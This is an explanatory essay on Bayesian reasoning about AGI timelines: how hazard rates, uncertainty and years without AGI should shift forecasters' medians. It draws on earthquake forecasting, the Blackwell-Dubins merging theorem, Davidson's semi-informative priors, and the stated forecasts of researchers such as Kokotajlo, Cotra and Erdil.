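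Most people find this combination hard. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) asked 61 students to imagine looking for a letter. There was an 80% chance that an assistant had put it in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it was somewhere else. The students imagined opening drawers one at a time and finding nothing. They then had to judge how likely the letter was to be in the desk, and how likely it was to be in the next drawer.

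If L is the original chance that the letter is in the desk and n the number of drawers, then after i empty drawers the two answers are

chance that it is in the desk = L(n - i) / (n - iL)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L / (n - iL)

The chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven. The chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 11%, 17% and 33% at the same points. Falk and colleagues call these the long-run and short-run hope functions. They describe a geneticist whose dean had said he might phone between 10 and 11 one morning. By half past ten, the geneticist rightly thought the call was less likely to come at all, and he was also rightly more nervous about putting the next bottle of fruit flies to sleep, in case the phone rang while he was examining them.

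Only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right, and none got the numbers right. In two-thirds of their answers, they held fixed a probability that should have changed. Some kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, and others kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10%. Falk and colleagues suggest that the students saw the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, when it described what they knew about the letter.

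Students did much better when the desk had ten drawers and two of them were locked. The answer can then be found by counting, since after one drawer turns out to be empty, seven of the remaining nine are unlocked. A third of a new group of 54 solved this version, but none of them could then solve a problem about a late bus that has the same mathematics.

An AGI forecaster can make both of the students' mistakes. Someone might give an 80% chance of AGI within eight years, spread evenly, and leave 20% for later dates or "never", which correspond to the locked drawers. After four years without AGI, their chance for the same deadline should fall to 67%, while their chance for the coming year should rise from 10% to 17%. Repeating "80%" is like ignoring the empty drawers, and repeating "10% a year" is also wrong.

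### Why not knowing the hazard makes it fall

In the desk example, the hazard rises because each empty drawer leaves fewer to search. For a forecaster who is unsure how hard AGI is, the hazard falls over time, and it can fall steeply even in a mixture of just two constant hazards.

Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AGI is easy, with a 30% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 2% chance. The chance for the first year is the average, 16%. If AGI doesn't arrive, Bayes' rule lowers the forecaster's belief that it is easy from 50% to 42%, and the chance for the second year is 14%. After five years without AGI, the chance for the next year is 6%, and after ten it is 3%. The chance falls only because the forecaster becomes more confident that AGI is hard, since the yearly chance in each case stays constant.

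This forecaster's median starts about 6 years away. One year without AGI moves it to just over 10 years from the original start, a slip of four years, so a median can slip by more than two years in a single year. The slip is large because the easy case makes the hazard high now, while most of the remaining probability around the median belongs to the hard case.

The falling-hazard formula m/(m+t) is such a mixture, with a continuous range of possible rates instead of two. A forecaster gets it by treating the unknown yearly rate as exponentially distributed with an average of 1/m, which makes higher rates progressively less plausible. The short forecaster's average rate starts at 0.2 a year. After s years without AGI it is 1/(m+s), or 0.1 after five years.

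Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a more general result for the log-logistic family, which includes m/(m+t). Every curve in the family with a slope parameter of 1 or less is a mixture of constant hazards. If the slope is above 1, the hazard rises and then falls, which no mixture of constant hazards can produce. Zhao studies AI agents failing at tasks, and the result means that a falling hazard across many tasks doesn't show that agents become more reliable as a task goes on, because some tasks may be harder than others. AGI is a single event, so the mixture is instead over the hazards that the forecaster considers possible for it.

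Seismologists had a similar argument about whether a long quiet spell on a fault means that the next earthquake is close. Davis, Jackson and Kagan (1989), in *The longer it has been since the last earthquake*, showed that it can mean the reverse, even if strain is building up, when nobody knows the average interval between earthquakes. This is because a long quiet spell is itself evidence that the intervals are long. In their calculations, the estimated risk begins to drop once the quiet spell is longer than the estimated interval.

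They applied this to Parkfield, on the San Andreas Fault in California. According to the US Geological Survey, two seismologists, Bakun and Lindh, had predicted in 1985 with 95% confidence that a moderate earthquake would strike there between 1985 and 1993. Davis, Jackson and Kagan put the chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake in the next five years at only about 34%, and expected it to fall with each uneventful year after 1988. The predicted earthquake had not come by the end of 1993. A magnitude 6 earthquake struck in 2004, but Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that it differed from the predicted one in character as well as timing.

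One fault is too little evidence to tell which method is better, but it shows what happens when a confident forecast fails. At the end of 1993, anyone who had held the 1985 forecast would have had to build a new one from the 5% probability they had put outside the window, and few people think carefully about how to distribute that 5%.

Past events limit how far a quiet spell can move the estimate. On another stretch of the fault, where the record held ten earthquakes, the current quiet spell hardly changed Davis, Jackson and Kagan's result. Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, give a formula for the case where the hazard is constant but its rate is unknown. The best estimate of the average interval is the total time observed, including the current wait, divided by the number of intervals, including the unfinished one. Another quiet year therefore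 adds a whole year to the estimate if there are no past intervals on record, but only a tenth of a year if there are nine.

AGI has never arrived, so there are no past intervals from which to estimate its rate. A year without AGI therefore counts most for someone who relies only on the length of the wait. The forecaster with short timelines and a falling hazard behaves this way, since their median remaining wait grows by a year every year. People who extrapolate from computing power or test results have other evidence about the rate, so the wait should move them less.

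### When "always five years away" makes sense

People often mock predictions that a technology is always the same number of years away. The slip formula shows when such a prediction is coherent. The remaining median stays the same only if the median date slips by exactly one year per year, which requires the hazard now to equal the hazard at the median, and to go on doing so. In practice this means a constant hazard. (A hazard that went up and down in a cycle as long as the remaining median would also work, but nobody seems to believe in one.)

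Sornette and Knopoff prove the matching result for the average remaining wait, which stays the same only for the exponential distribution, where the hazard is constant. The wait eventually shrinks if a distribution's tail falls off faster than an exponential, and eventually grows if it falls off more slowly. With a log-normal, which rises to a peak and has a long tail, the wait shrinks at first and grows later. A forecast shaped like Kokotajlo's could plausibly do the same, with the date slipping by less than a year per year now and by more than a year per year once the peak is well past. Sornette and Knopoff warn that the long-run answer depends on the far tail, about which there is the least evidence.

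A forecaster whose median is "always five years away" must assume a constant hazard and also be sure of its rate, because uncertainty about the rate makes the median remaining time grow with each year that passes without AGI. This is a strange thing to be confident about, since it means knowing precisely how likely AGI is each year while having no idea when it will arrive.

The chance a forecaster gives to AGI in the coming year is a quick test of whether waiting alone can keep their median the same distance away. With a constant hazard, that chance must be 13% if the median is always five years away and 3.4% if it is always 20 years away. A forecaster with short timelines and a rising hazard who still announces "five years" every January fails this test. The year without AGI should have moved their median date later by days rather than a year, so either other news explains the rest of the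 shift or the forecaster has made a mistake.

If the hazard is rising, a forecaster who keeps saying AGI is five years away soon becomes hard to excuse. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher writing in 2023 about how people's worries over AI change, points out that people should give at most a 1/x chance to their credence in something ever becoming x times higher. The short forecaster with a rising hazard starts with only a 0.4% chance that AGI will take more than ten years. Saying "still five years away" after five years would raise that chance to 50%, a 128-fold increase, so by Carlsmith's rule the forecaster should have started with at most a 0.8% chance of ever saying it. With a constant hazard, the increase is only from 25% to 50%, so the rule allows a chance of up to 50%, which is also the chance of getting through five years without AGI.

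A forecast can also recede and still be coherent. The short forecaster with a falling hazard can follow the same original distribution while saying today that AGI is 5 years away and, after five years without it, that it is 10 years away.

### Why forecasters shouldn't make the shift in advance

A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard and has a median AGI date 5 years away thinks there is an 87% chance that, at the end of the year, their median date will be one year later than it is now. If they can predict this shift, it seems they should move the date now.

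Forecasters who expect a year without AGI shouldn't push back their dates in advance, because they would be ignoring the 13% chance that AGI arrives that year. Suppose the chance of AGI within the original five years starts at 50%. A year without AGI lowers it to 42.6%, a loss of 7.4 points, while AGI's arrival would raise it to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the loss and the gain are both 6.5 points, so they cancel.

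Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the general rule. For any hypothesis H and any observation E that may or may not occur,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the probabilities someone might hold after seeing the evidence, and it must equal the probability they held before. So a likely small shift in one direction has to balance an unlikely large shift in the other.

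The rule applies to probabilities and averages, but not to medians. For the short forecaster with a constant hazard, the average arrival date is 7.2 years away. A year without AGI, which has an 87% chance, moves that date one year later. An arrival during the year, which has a 13% chance, moves it 6.7 years earlier on average, so the expected change is zero. The median date also moves one year later after a year without AGI, but an arrival would move it only about four and a half years earlier, so on average the median moves later.

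Carlsmith uses an election to make the same point about direction. If you are 99% sure who won and are about to open a newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise. You can't raise it in advance, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero.

People can rightly expect to see evidence against something they believe. Carlsmith thinks evidence should usually move people towards the truth, so someone who thinks a claim is true should usually expect to grow surer of it. He describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead, and 10% sure that any waterfall would be big enough to kill you. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You expect to see no sign, so you expect your chance of dying to rise from 8% to 10%, even though you also expect to survive.

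The short forecaster can also consistently expect AGI fairly soon and expect to become less sure of it next year. With a constant hazard, this person is 75% sure that AGI will arrive within ten years, and 87% sure that by the end of this year their confidence in its arrival by that same date will have dropped to 71%.

Carlsmith adds that the waterfall example works only if you can't hear the waterfall from upstream. AGI may well give advance warning. If it is two years off, AI systems will probably be improving in ways that show it is close, and forecasters could make the large shift towards earlier dates well before it arrives. A forecaster who expects such signs should also count their absence as evidence, in addition to the absence of AGI itself.

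People have made the opposite complaint about forecasters whose dates keep getting earlier. In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, two researchers then at Epoch AI, compared their timelines. Erdil's median for AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely had been about 40 years away in November 2023 and was now about 30. Barnett, whose own median for the relevant capabilities was 10 to 15 years, asked about advice he used to hear, to "just update all the way". On that advice, if all of Erdil's recent changes had been in one direction, perhaps he should adopt Barnett's view at once.

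Erdil replied that he hadn't changed his mind often enough to conclude that he was biased. This seems right. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would all go the same way a quarter of the time. And since the direction of a revision can be predictable, a run of small revisions in the same direction is even weaker evidence of bias. The average change is a better test. If, averaging over everything that might happen, Erdil expected his median to be 25 years away after the next few revisions, he would have good reason to shorten it now. But his past revisions alone don't justify that expectation, and they certainly don't justify adopting Barnett's exact timeline.

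The passing of time can't explain why Erdil moved his dates earlier, because years without AGI only push a forecaster's dates later. He told Barnett that the biggest reason was AI companies' revenue, which had kept growing faster than he had predicted. As Erdil and Barnett both noted, they had once expected a much longer wait for AGI, and they may simply have started with different forecasts and updated on the same news.

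## When two forecasters would come to agree

If Erdil and Barnett started with different forecasts and update on the same news, it seems they should eventually agree. Agreement could mean that their median dates meet, that their whole distributions match, or that they come to trust each model of AI progress to the same degree. Two forecasters can get closer in one of these ways while staying just as far apart in another.

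### Median dates and whole distributions

Suppose the short and long forecasters, whose medians start 5 and 25 years away, learn nothing except that AGI has not arrived. With constant or falling hazards, each such year moves both medians by the same amount, so they stay 20 years apart however long the wait. But with falling hazards, that gap shrinks relative to the time remaining until each median. After 20 years the medians are 25 and 45 years away, so their ratio has dropped from 5 to 1.8.

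With rising hazards, the medians approach each other, but only because the passing years push the short forecaster's median date later while the long forecaster's hardly moves. After ten years without AGI, the short forecaster's median is about five months away and the long forecaster's is 15.5 years away. After 20 years, the medians are about five weeks and 8.7 years away.

We can compare the forecasters' whole distributions using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. With constant hazards, they disagree most about whether AGI will arrive in the next 14.5 years. The short forecaster gives that an 86.6% chance and the long forecaster 33.1%, a difference of 53.5 percentage points. However long they wait without AGI, each forecaster's probability for the next 14.5 years stays the same, so their distributions never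 get closer.

Each cell in the table gives the figure today, after 10 years without AGI and after 20.

| Shape | Years between the median dates | Ratio of remaining medians | Largest disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 20, 20, 20 | 5, 5, 5 | 53.5, 53.5, 53.5 |
| Falling | 20, 20, 20 | 5, 2.3, 1.8 | 38.2, 20.9, 14.6 |
| Rising | 20, 15.1, 8.6 | 5, 39, 84 | 95.4, 95.4, 95.4 |

With falling hazards, the distributions converge even though the median dates don't. After about 36 years without AGI, the forecasters' probabilities for any event differ by at most ten percentage points, because both have spread their probability so widely that 20 years makes little difference. With rising hazards, only the median dates converge. After ten years, the short forecaster is 99% sure that AGI will come within the next 2.3 years, while the long forecaster gives that a 4% chance.

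Some real forecasts look like the falling case. In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil compared their forecasts for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Erdil, whose median was 40 years, gave a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. The falling-hazard formula with a median of 40 gives 35% and 19%. Ord points out that the three forecasts had the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a lot despite their very different medians.

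After ten years without AGI, the short forecaster with a rising hazard still says "about five months", which no sensible person would do. Someone who had originally given only a 0.4% chance to waiting that long would surely have begun to doubt the formula. Suppose they had started out 99% sure of it and had given the other 1% to the long forecaster's distribution. After ten years without AGI, that 1% would have grown to 71%, and their median would be about 11 years away. A forecaster who holds one rigid model can't learn that it is wrong, so it is more realistic to assume that people spread their trust over several.

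### Trust in the same models

Two hypothetical forecasters both consider a fast model of AI progress and a slow one. Each model assumes a constant hazard rate for AGI, with a median arrival time of 5 years in the fast model and 25 years in the slow one. One forecaster assigns the fast model a probability of 80%, and the other assigns it 20%.

The two forecasters' odds on the fast model are 4:1 and 1:4, which differ by a factor of 16. They agree on what each model predicts, so a year without AGI divides both their odds by 1.12, and the factor of 16 never changes. Their credences get closer only because both fall towards zero.

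| Years without AGI | Trust in the fast model, 80% forecaster | Trust in the fast model, 20% forecaster | Years between their medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 11.8 |
| 10 | 57% | 8% | 13.4 |
| 20 | 30% | 3% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 10% | 1% | 3.3 |

The two forecasters' credences take about 32 years to come within ten percentage points of each other. In the first decade, their medians move further apart even as their credences converge.

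AGI's arrival wouldn't make the two forecasters agree on which model was right either. If it came in the first year, the 80% forecaster would become 95% sure that the fast model had been right, and the 20% forecaster only 54% sure. They might keep disagreeing about the explanation indefinitely, even though they would agree on the date.

Cotra described her dispute with Kokotajlo in similar terms. She gave his scenario about 25% and he gave it about 50%, which she called "literally one bit of evidence" that one of them saw and the other didn't. (In odds, 1:3 against 1:1 is a factor of 3, or about 1.6 bits.) She thought it was easy to find one bit of evidence but hard to argue about whether it really was one. Waiting instead of arguing would be slow. With the fast and slow models above, it takes ten years without AGI to move someone from 50% to 25%, and someone who started at 25% would also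 move lower in that time.

Erdil's disagreement with Cotra was partly about weights too. He gave a 50% chance that models based on computing power capture all or most of what matters, and said that if he were sure of them he would more or less share her forecast. Cotra argued that such a broad hypothesis deserved a higher probability, and that AI's progress so far should count strongly in its favour. Erdil replied that he expected more computing power to make AI more interesting even if it could never produce AGI, so for him the progress was only weak evidence for the hypothesis. When people disagree about what each model predicts, the factor between their odds can shrink or grow as they watch the same events.

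The dialogue includes a small test of this. Kokotajlo wrote a six-step scenario that ended in superintelligence in 2026. For each step, all three participants gave their chance of AGI by 2027 if events followed the scenario that far.

| Events have followed the scenario until | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its starting point | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| AI roughly doubles AI researchers' productivity (step 4) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
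| AI does nearly all the work of AI research (step 5) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's odds differed by a factor of 16 at the start, as in the invented example, and by a factor of 21 at step four, but matched at step five. Erdil said he took step five to mean an AI that could do basically all the work of running an AI lab, which he thought would almost certainly be AGI already. If it could automate only the research, his probability would be far below 95%. On his reading, he and Kokotajlo would agree only once AGI had more or less arrived.

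### Complete agreement after six years

Forecasters can also come to agree much sooner, and on weak evidence. Suppose the short forecaster thinks today's methods have a 60% chance of producing AGI within six years, spread evenly over those years. If those methods fail, the short forecaster has no better idea than the long forecaster of when AGI will come, so the other 40% follows the long forecaster's distribution. The short forecaster's median is then about 4.5 years away.

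After six years without AGI, all of the 60% has been ruled out. Only the long forecaster's distribution remains, at 40% of its original size, and conditioning scales it back up. The two forecasters now give the same probability to every future date, so their medians also match.

Most of the change comes after the third year. If the long forecaster's hazard is constant, the short forecaster's remaining median falls from 4.5 to 3.5 years over the first three years, then rises to 9 years after the fourth, 16 after the fifth and 25 after the sixth. The original forecast implied these changes, though an outsider might think the forecaster had lost confidence in it.

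The cumulative likelihood ratio after six years is only 2.5:1 in the long forecaster's favour, because the short forecaster gave six years without AGI 40% of the probability that the long forecaster did. A judge who started at 50:50 would be 71% confident that the long forecaster's original forecast was better, and would stay there forever, since the two forecasts are identical from then on. The short forecaster can completely change their forecast on such weak evidence because they were never confident about what would happen if the six years passed.

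The two forecasts match exactly only because they share the same fallback. If the short forecaster's fallback were a constant hazard with a median of 15 years, the forecasts would still differ by up to 19 points after the six years.

### Whether AGI gets less likely when the computing boom ends

Many people who expect AGI soon argue roughly that AI has improved quickly while companies have increased its computing power at an extraordinary rate that they can't sustain for long. On this view, if the boom ends without AGI, the yearly chance of AGI should fall.

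*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, sets out the argument in detail. The computing power available for AI has roughly tripled each year, partly because chipmakers have switched capacity from phones to AI. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced capacity, so that source of growth is running out. After that, growth depends on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. From 2029, chip production might grow by only 20% a year. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by about 50% a year. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five, or five to seven if the number of researchers also stopped growing quickly.

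Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Each tenfold increase in the scale of a computing project adds about a year to the time it takes to build, and investors want to see returns from one project before they pay for the next. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster would be built in about 2035 instead of about 2030.

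80,000 Hours concludes that the yearly chance of AI that can contribute to AI research drops substantially if nobody has built it by 2028–2032. Its very rough odds are 40% for transformative effects from AI in the next few years, 30% for such effects later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else. If "the next few years" runs to the end of 2029, these odds imply a yearly chance of about 15% until then and 11% from 2030 to 2035. That decline is fairly gentle, so most of the drop would have to come after 2035. The author warns that the figures can move by 25 points depending on the day.

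If someone held this forecast and reached 2036 without transformative AI, only the 30% of their probability that they had placed on later dates would remain. The wait would be evidence of at most 3.3:1 against their forecast, and by then they might sound just like someone who had expected a slow transition all along.

In Habryka's dialogue, the same idea appeared as the "compute overhang", the room to build bigger AI systems just by spending more on readily available chips. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would come before the overhang ran out. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace nearly all remote workers would arrive within three or four years, by which time she expected a training run to cost tens of billions of dollars. She expected slower progress afterwards, when companies would need new data centres and chip factories.

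Habryka suggested that an overhang makes forecasts diverge, because people who think it is big enough to produce AGI will give early dates, people who don't will give much later ones, and few will choose dates in between. This could make two people's graphs look more different than their beliefs are. Suppose Kokotajlo had given the overhang a 50% chance of producing AGI, Cotra had given it 25%, and they had agreed about everything after it. If the overhang had ended without AGI, that would have favored Cotra's forecast by only 1.5 to 1, but it would have removed their whole disagreement about dates.

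How far the chance of AGI falls depends on whether software can keep improving without much more hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025) model how the length of task that AI can complete depends on computing power. Using OpenAI's projections of its own computing power, they estimate that AI will reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the past trend suggests. But their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up AI research enough to make up for slow hardware growth. Kokotajlo expected one, guessing in 2023 that research would still accelerate rapidly, though somewhat less, with hardware held constant. Someone who agrees with him has less reason to adopt the view of a forecaster with long timelines when the boom ends.

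It is also hard to say when the boom will end. Cotra's three or four years end between late 2026 and late 2027, but 80,000 Hours now expects the drivers of AI progress to continue until at least 2028, and thinks trillions of dollars in AI revenue might pay for ways around the later bottlenecks. If the boom lasts longer than expected, a forecaster who is counting on it to produce AGI can reasonably keep doing so, which also postpones any agreement.

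Two forecasters may both become less certain when the boom ends, even if they come to agree. Around the start of 2026, a reader asked the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whether another year of data would narrow its forecast of when coding will be fully automated. One of the modellers replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty might grow if full automation came to look further away. Computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

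### What the Blackwell-Dubins theorem guarantees

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when people with different opinions will come to agree. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises it as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, gives the exact statement. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless series of observations, which both of them see. "Not too opinionated" means that if P gives an event zero probability, so does Q. In other words, P never rules out anything that Q thinks possible. After n observations, let d_n be the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire future:

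d_n = the largest value, over all events A, of |P(A given the first n observations) - Q(A given the first n observations)|

By the theorem, d_n shrinks to zero with probability one under Q. If Q also gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P, then d_n shrinks to zero with probability one under P too.

The proof uses the likelihood ratio Z_n, which is Q's probability for the observations so far divided by P's. Under the theorem's condition, Q is certain that this ratio will settle down to some positive number, Z_∞. The distance between the two forecasts is

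d_n = (P's average of |Z_∞ - Z_n|, given the first n observations) / (2 × Z_n)

Two forecasters agree about the future once no future observation can change the likelihood ratio between them. In the six-year example, the ratio reaches 2.5 and stays there, so the distance between their forecasts is then zero.

In the AGI case, the forecasters observe each year whether AGI has arrived. The short and long forecasters with constant hazards meet the theorem's condition in both directions, since both think AGI could arrive in any year and both are certain it will arrive eventually. The theorem therefore guarantees that they will agree, but they do so only when AGI arrives and both can see the date. Until then they remain 53.5 points apart. If AGI never arrived, they would never agree, but both give that outcome zero probability, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also puts no limit on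 how long agreement could take.

The theorem is more useful for things that happen repeatedly, but even then it doesn't give the time needed to reach agreement. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist who expects 89%, who both update on the flips. Across 80 simulated coins, the distance between them had fallen below 30 points in only 14% of cases after 500 flips, and in 68% after 2,000. Agreement took longest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, because the optimist had given such coins almost no probability. Forecasting AGI differs from forecasting these coins because the observations end when AGI first arrives.

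*Compatible measures and merging* (1996) considers a weaker kind of agreement, covering only events in the near future. Forecasters whose hazard rates fall over time reach it fairly quickly. Their probabilities of AGI in the coming year start 13 percentage points apart and are less than 2 points apart after 20 years without AGI. If the hazard rates are constant, the probabilities stay 10 points apart until AGI arrives.

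The theorem does cover an endless wait if both forecasters give some probability to AGI never arriving. Suppose each gives "never" a 10% probability and keeps a constant hazard for the other 90%. Their largest disagreement starts at 48 points and grows to 71 after about 40 years without AGI. By then the short forecaster, who expected AGI soon if at all, is 97% sure that it will never come, while the long forecaster is only 25% sure. They don't get within ten points of each other until almost 160 years have passed.

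## Whether to count years, research effort or computing power

The short and long forecasters count years from today, but most people date the field of AI from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. By the end of 2026, researchers will have gone seventy years without building AGI. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) is the fullest published attempt to work out what that failure implies. Davidson wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

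Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year this person hears how much research and computing power has gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet, but learns nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson then works out how likely this person should think AGI is in the years ahead.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. The share of past days on which it rose is 100%, even after only three days, which is far too confident. Laplace supposed instead that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

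(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the ordinary share of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

Every trial for AGI so far has failed. If each calendar year is a trial, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects these figures because the rule makes early success too likely. Applied in 1956, with no trials on record, it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of AGI within ten years becomes 99% with monthly trials and 83% with two-year trials, because the first trial gets a 50% chance however long it is.

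Someone who relies on Laplace's rule has no reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year except past failures to develop it. Davidson compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. People know before a building goes up that most buildings last much longer than that.

### The four inputs

To bring in such background knowledge, Davidson lets the forecaster choose the numbers that Laplace fixed. After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

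v / (v/ftp + n)

Here ftp is the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first trial, and v is the number of "virtual successes", which sets how slowly the forecaster changes that chance. With ftp = 1/2 and v = 1, the formula is Laplace's rule. The other two inputs are the start date and the definition of a trial, which together determine n.

The first-trial probability matters most. Davidson estimates it from several groups of comparable cases and gives the most weight to ambitious technologies that a scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. His shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, includes the case of the atom bomb, which existed by 1945 even though nobody knew about the strong nuclear force in 1930. Because the list of 11 leaves out failures, he lowers the rate to about 1/300 a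 year.

Inventions that transform work and society are rarer. Davidson counts two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and infers that AGI's first-trial probability should be below about 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least relevant comparison, had about a 1/170 chance of being solved each year. He settles on a first-trial probability of 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, and calls all these arguments fairly weak.

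A low first-trial probability also limits how much failures can lower the estimate, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries isn't surprised by a few decades without it. Sixty-four failed years cut the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/2 to 1/66 if the first-trial probability was 1/2, but only from 1/300 to 1/364 if it was 1/300.

The number of virtual successes, v, represents how sure the forecaster was at the outset about AGI's difficulty. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 100 trials fail. With v = 1, the chance of success on the next trial halves to 1/200. With v = 0.1 it falls to 1/1100, which would suit someone who knew that AGI would be either very easy or very hard. With v = 10 it falls only to 1/110. Davidson finds the last two updates unreasonable and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The formula produces the falling-hazard shape at v = 1, and the hazard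 approaches a constant as v grows without limit.

The start date makes little difference within reason. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% if trials start in 1956 and 4.8% if they start in 2000. One could argue for starting in 5000 BC, since people have been trying to automate their work since then. Davidson weights each year by technological progress, which was very slow in ancient times, so the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 amount to only 139 trials and the chance is 3.1%. If every year counted equally, it would be 0.22%.

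With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and 64 failed years, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/364, or 0.2747%. If that year also passes without AGI, the chance for the following year is 1/365, or 0.2740%. The median time remaining until AGI rises from 363 years to 364.

The failures are also weak evidence about which first-trial probability was right. Davidson calculates that someone who gave 1/100 and 1/1000 equal weight in 1956 would have raised the weight on 1/1000 from 50% to 61% by the end of 2020. The 64 years without AGI therefore give a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favor of 1/1000, even though the two probabilities differ by a factor of ten. The sixty-fifth year multiplies that ratio by 1.005.

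### What counts as a trial

Counting calendar years gives 1974 the same weight as 2026, although AI research used far more researchers and computing power in 2026. Davidson therefore also tries counting each 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far and, separately, each 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system.

He uses percentages because of a common economic model of research. If A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant, then

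rate of change of A = δ × L × A^φ

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. Twentieth-century data suggest that φ is below 1, in which case the level of technology, A, is proportional to R^(1/(1-φ)), where R is the total researcher-years so far. If φ is 0.5, each 1% rise in R raises A by 2.01%, however large R already is. So if every 1% improvement in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, every 1% rise in total research is also as likely to produce it as any other.

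When effort or computing power grows by a fraction g in a year, the number of trials in that year is

ln(1 + g) / ln(1.01)

The logarithms are needed because 1% rises compound. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models grows fivefold a year, so g is 4 and a year contains 162 trials.

The estimate for the 1970s is rougher. In Davidson's figures, the price of computation fell by a factor of 10^11 between 1956 and 2020, so a fixed budget bought on average about 1.49 times as much each year as the year before. If the largest projects had constant budgets, a year in the 1970s contained about 40 trials, a quarter as many as a recent year. Prices didn't fall steadily and budgets may have grown, so the true ratio could be somewhat different.

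If trials are measured by research effort, the number in a year depends on how fast research grows rather than on the size of the field. Davidson prefers a growth rate of about 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers over the two decades to 2019. If research grew at that rate throughout, every year contains 10.5 trials, and a recent year counts for no more than a year in the 1970s.

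| What counts as a trial | Trials in a 1970s year | Trials in a recent year | Weight of the recent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1 | 1 | 1× |
| A 1% rise in total research, growing 11% a year | 10.5 | 10.5 | 1× |
| A 1% rise in the largest amount of computing power | about 40 | 162 | about 4× |
| One researcher-year, with research growing 11% a year | depends on the size of the field | depends on the size of the field | 185× over 50 years |

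The last row treats each year of one researcher's work as a separate trial. Davidson rejects this definition. If the number of researchers grew exponentially, a forecaster who used it would be as optimistic about the next year after a thousand years of failure as at the start.

A trial that happens 162 times a year needs a much lower first-trial probability than one that happens once a year, so the number of trials alone doesn't determine the chance of AGI. To convert between types of trial, Davidson assumes that research normally grows by 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, and that a year of such growth counts as one calendar-year trial. He then estimates that a 1% rise in research is equivalent to a 5% rise in computing power. He bases this on an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same performance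 44-fold in seven years, while total research roughly doubled.

By this conversion, a year of fivefold growth in computing power counts as 7.6 ordinary years of research. The central first-trial probability, adjusted for the failures so far, gives about a 1.4% chance of AGI in such a year, five times the chance from counting calendar years. If the year passes without AGI, the chance for another year of the same growth falls from 1.43% to 1.41%. A year without AGI therefore shifts the forecast several times more than it does when counting calendar years, but the shift is still very small.

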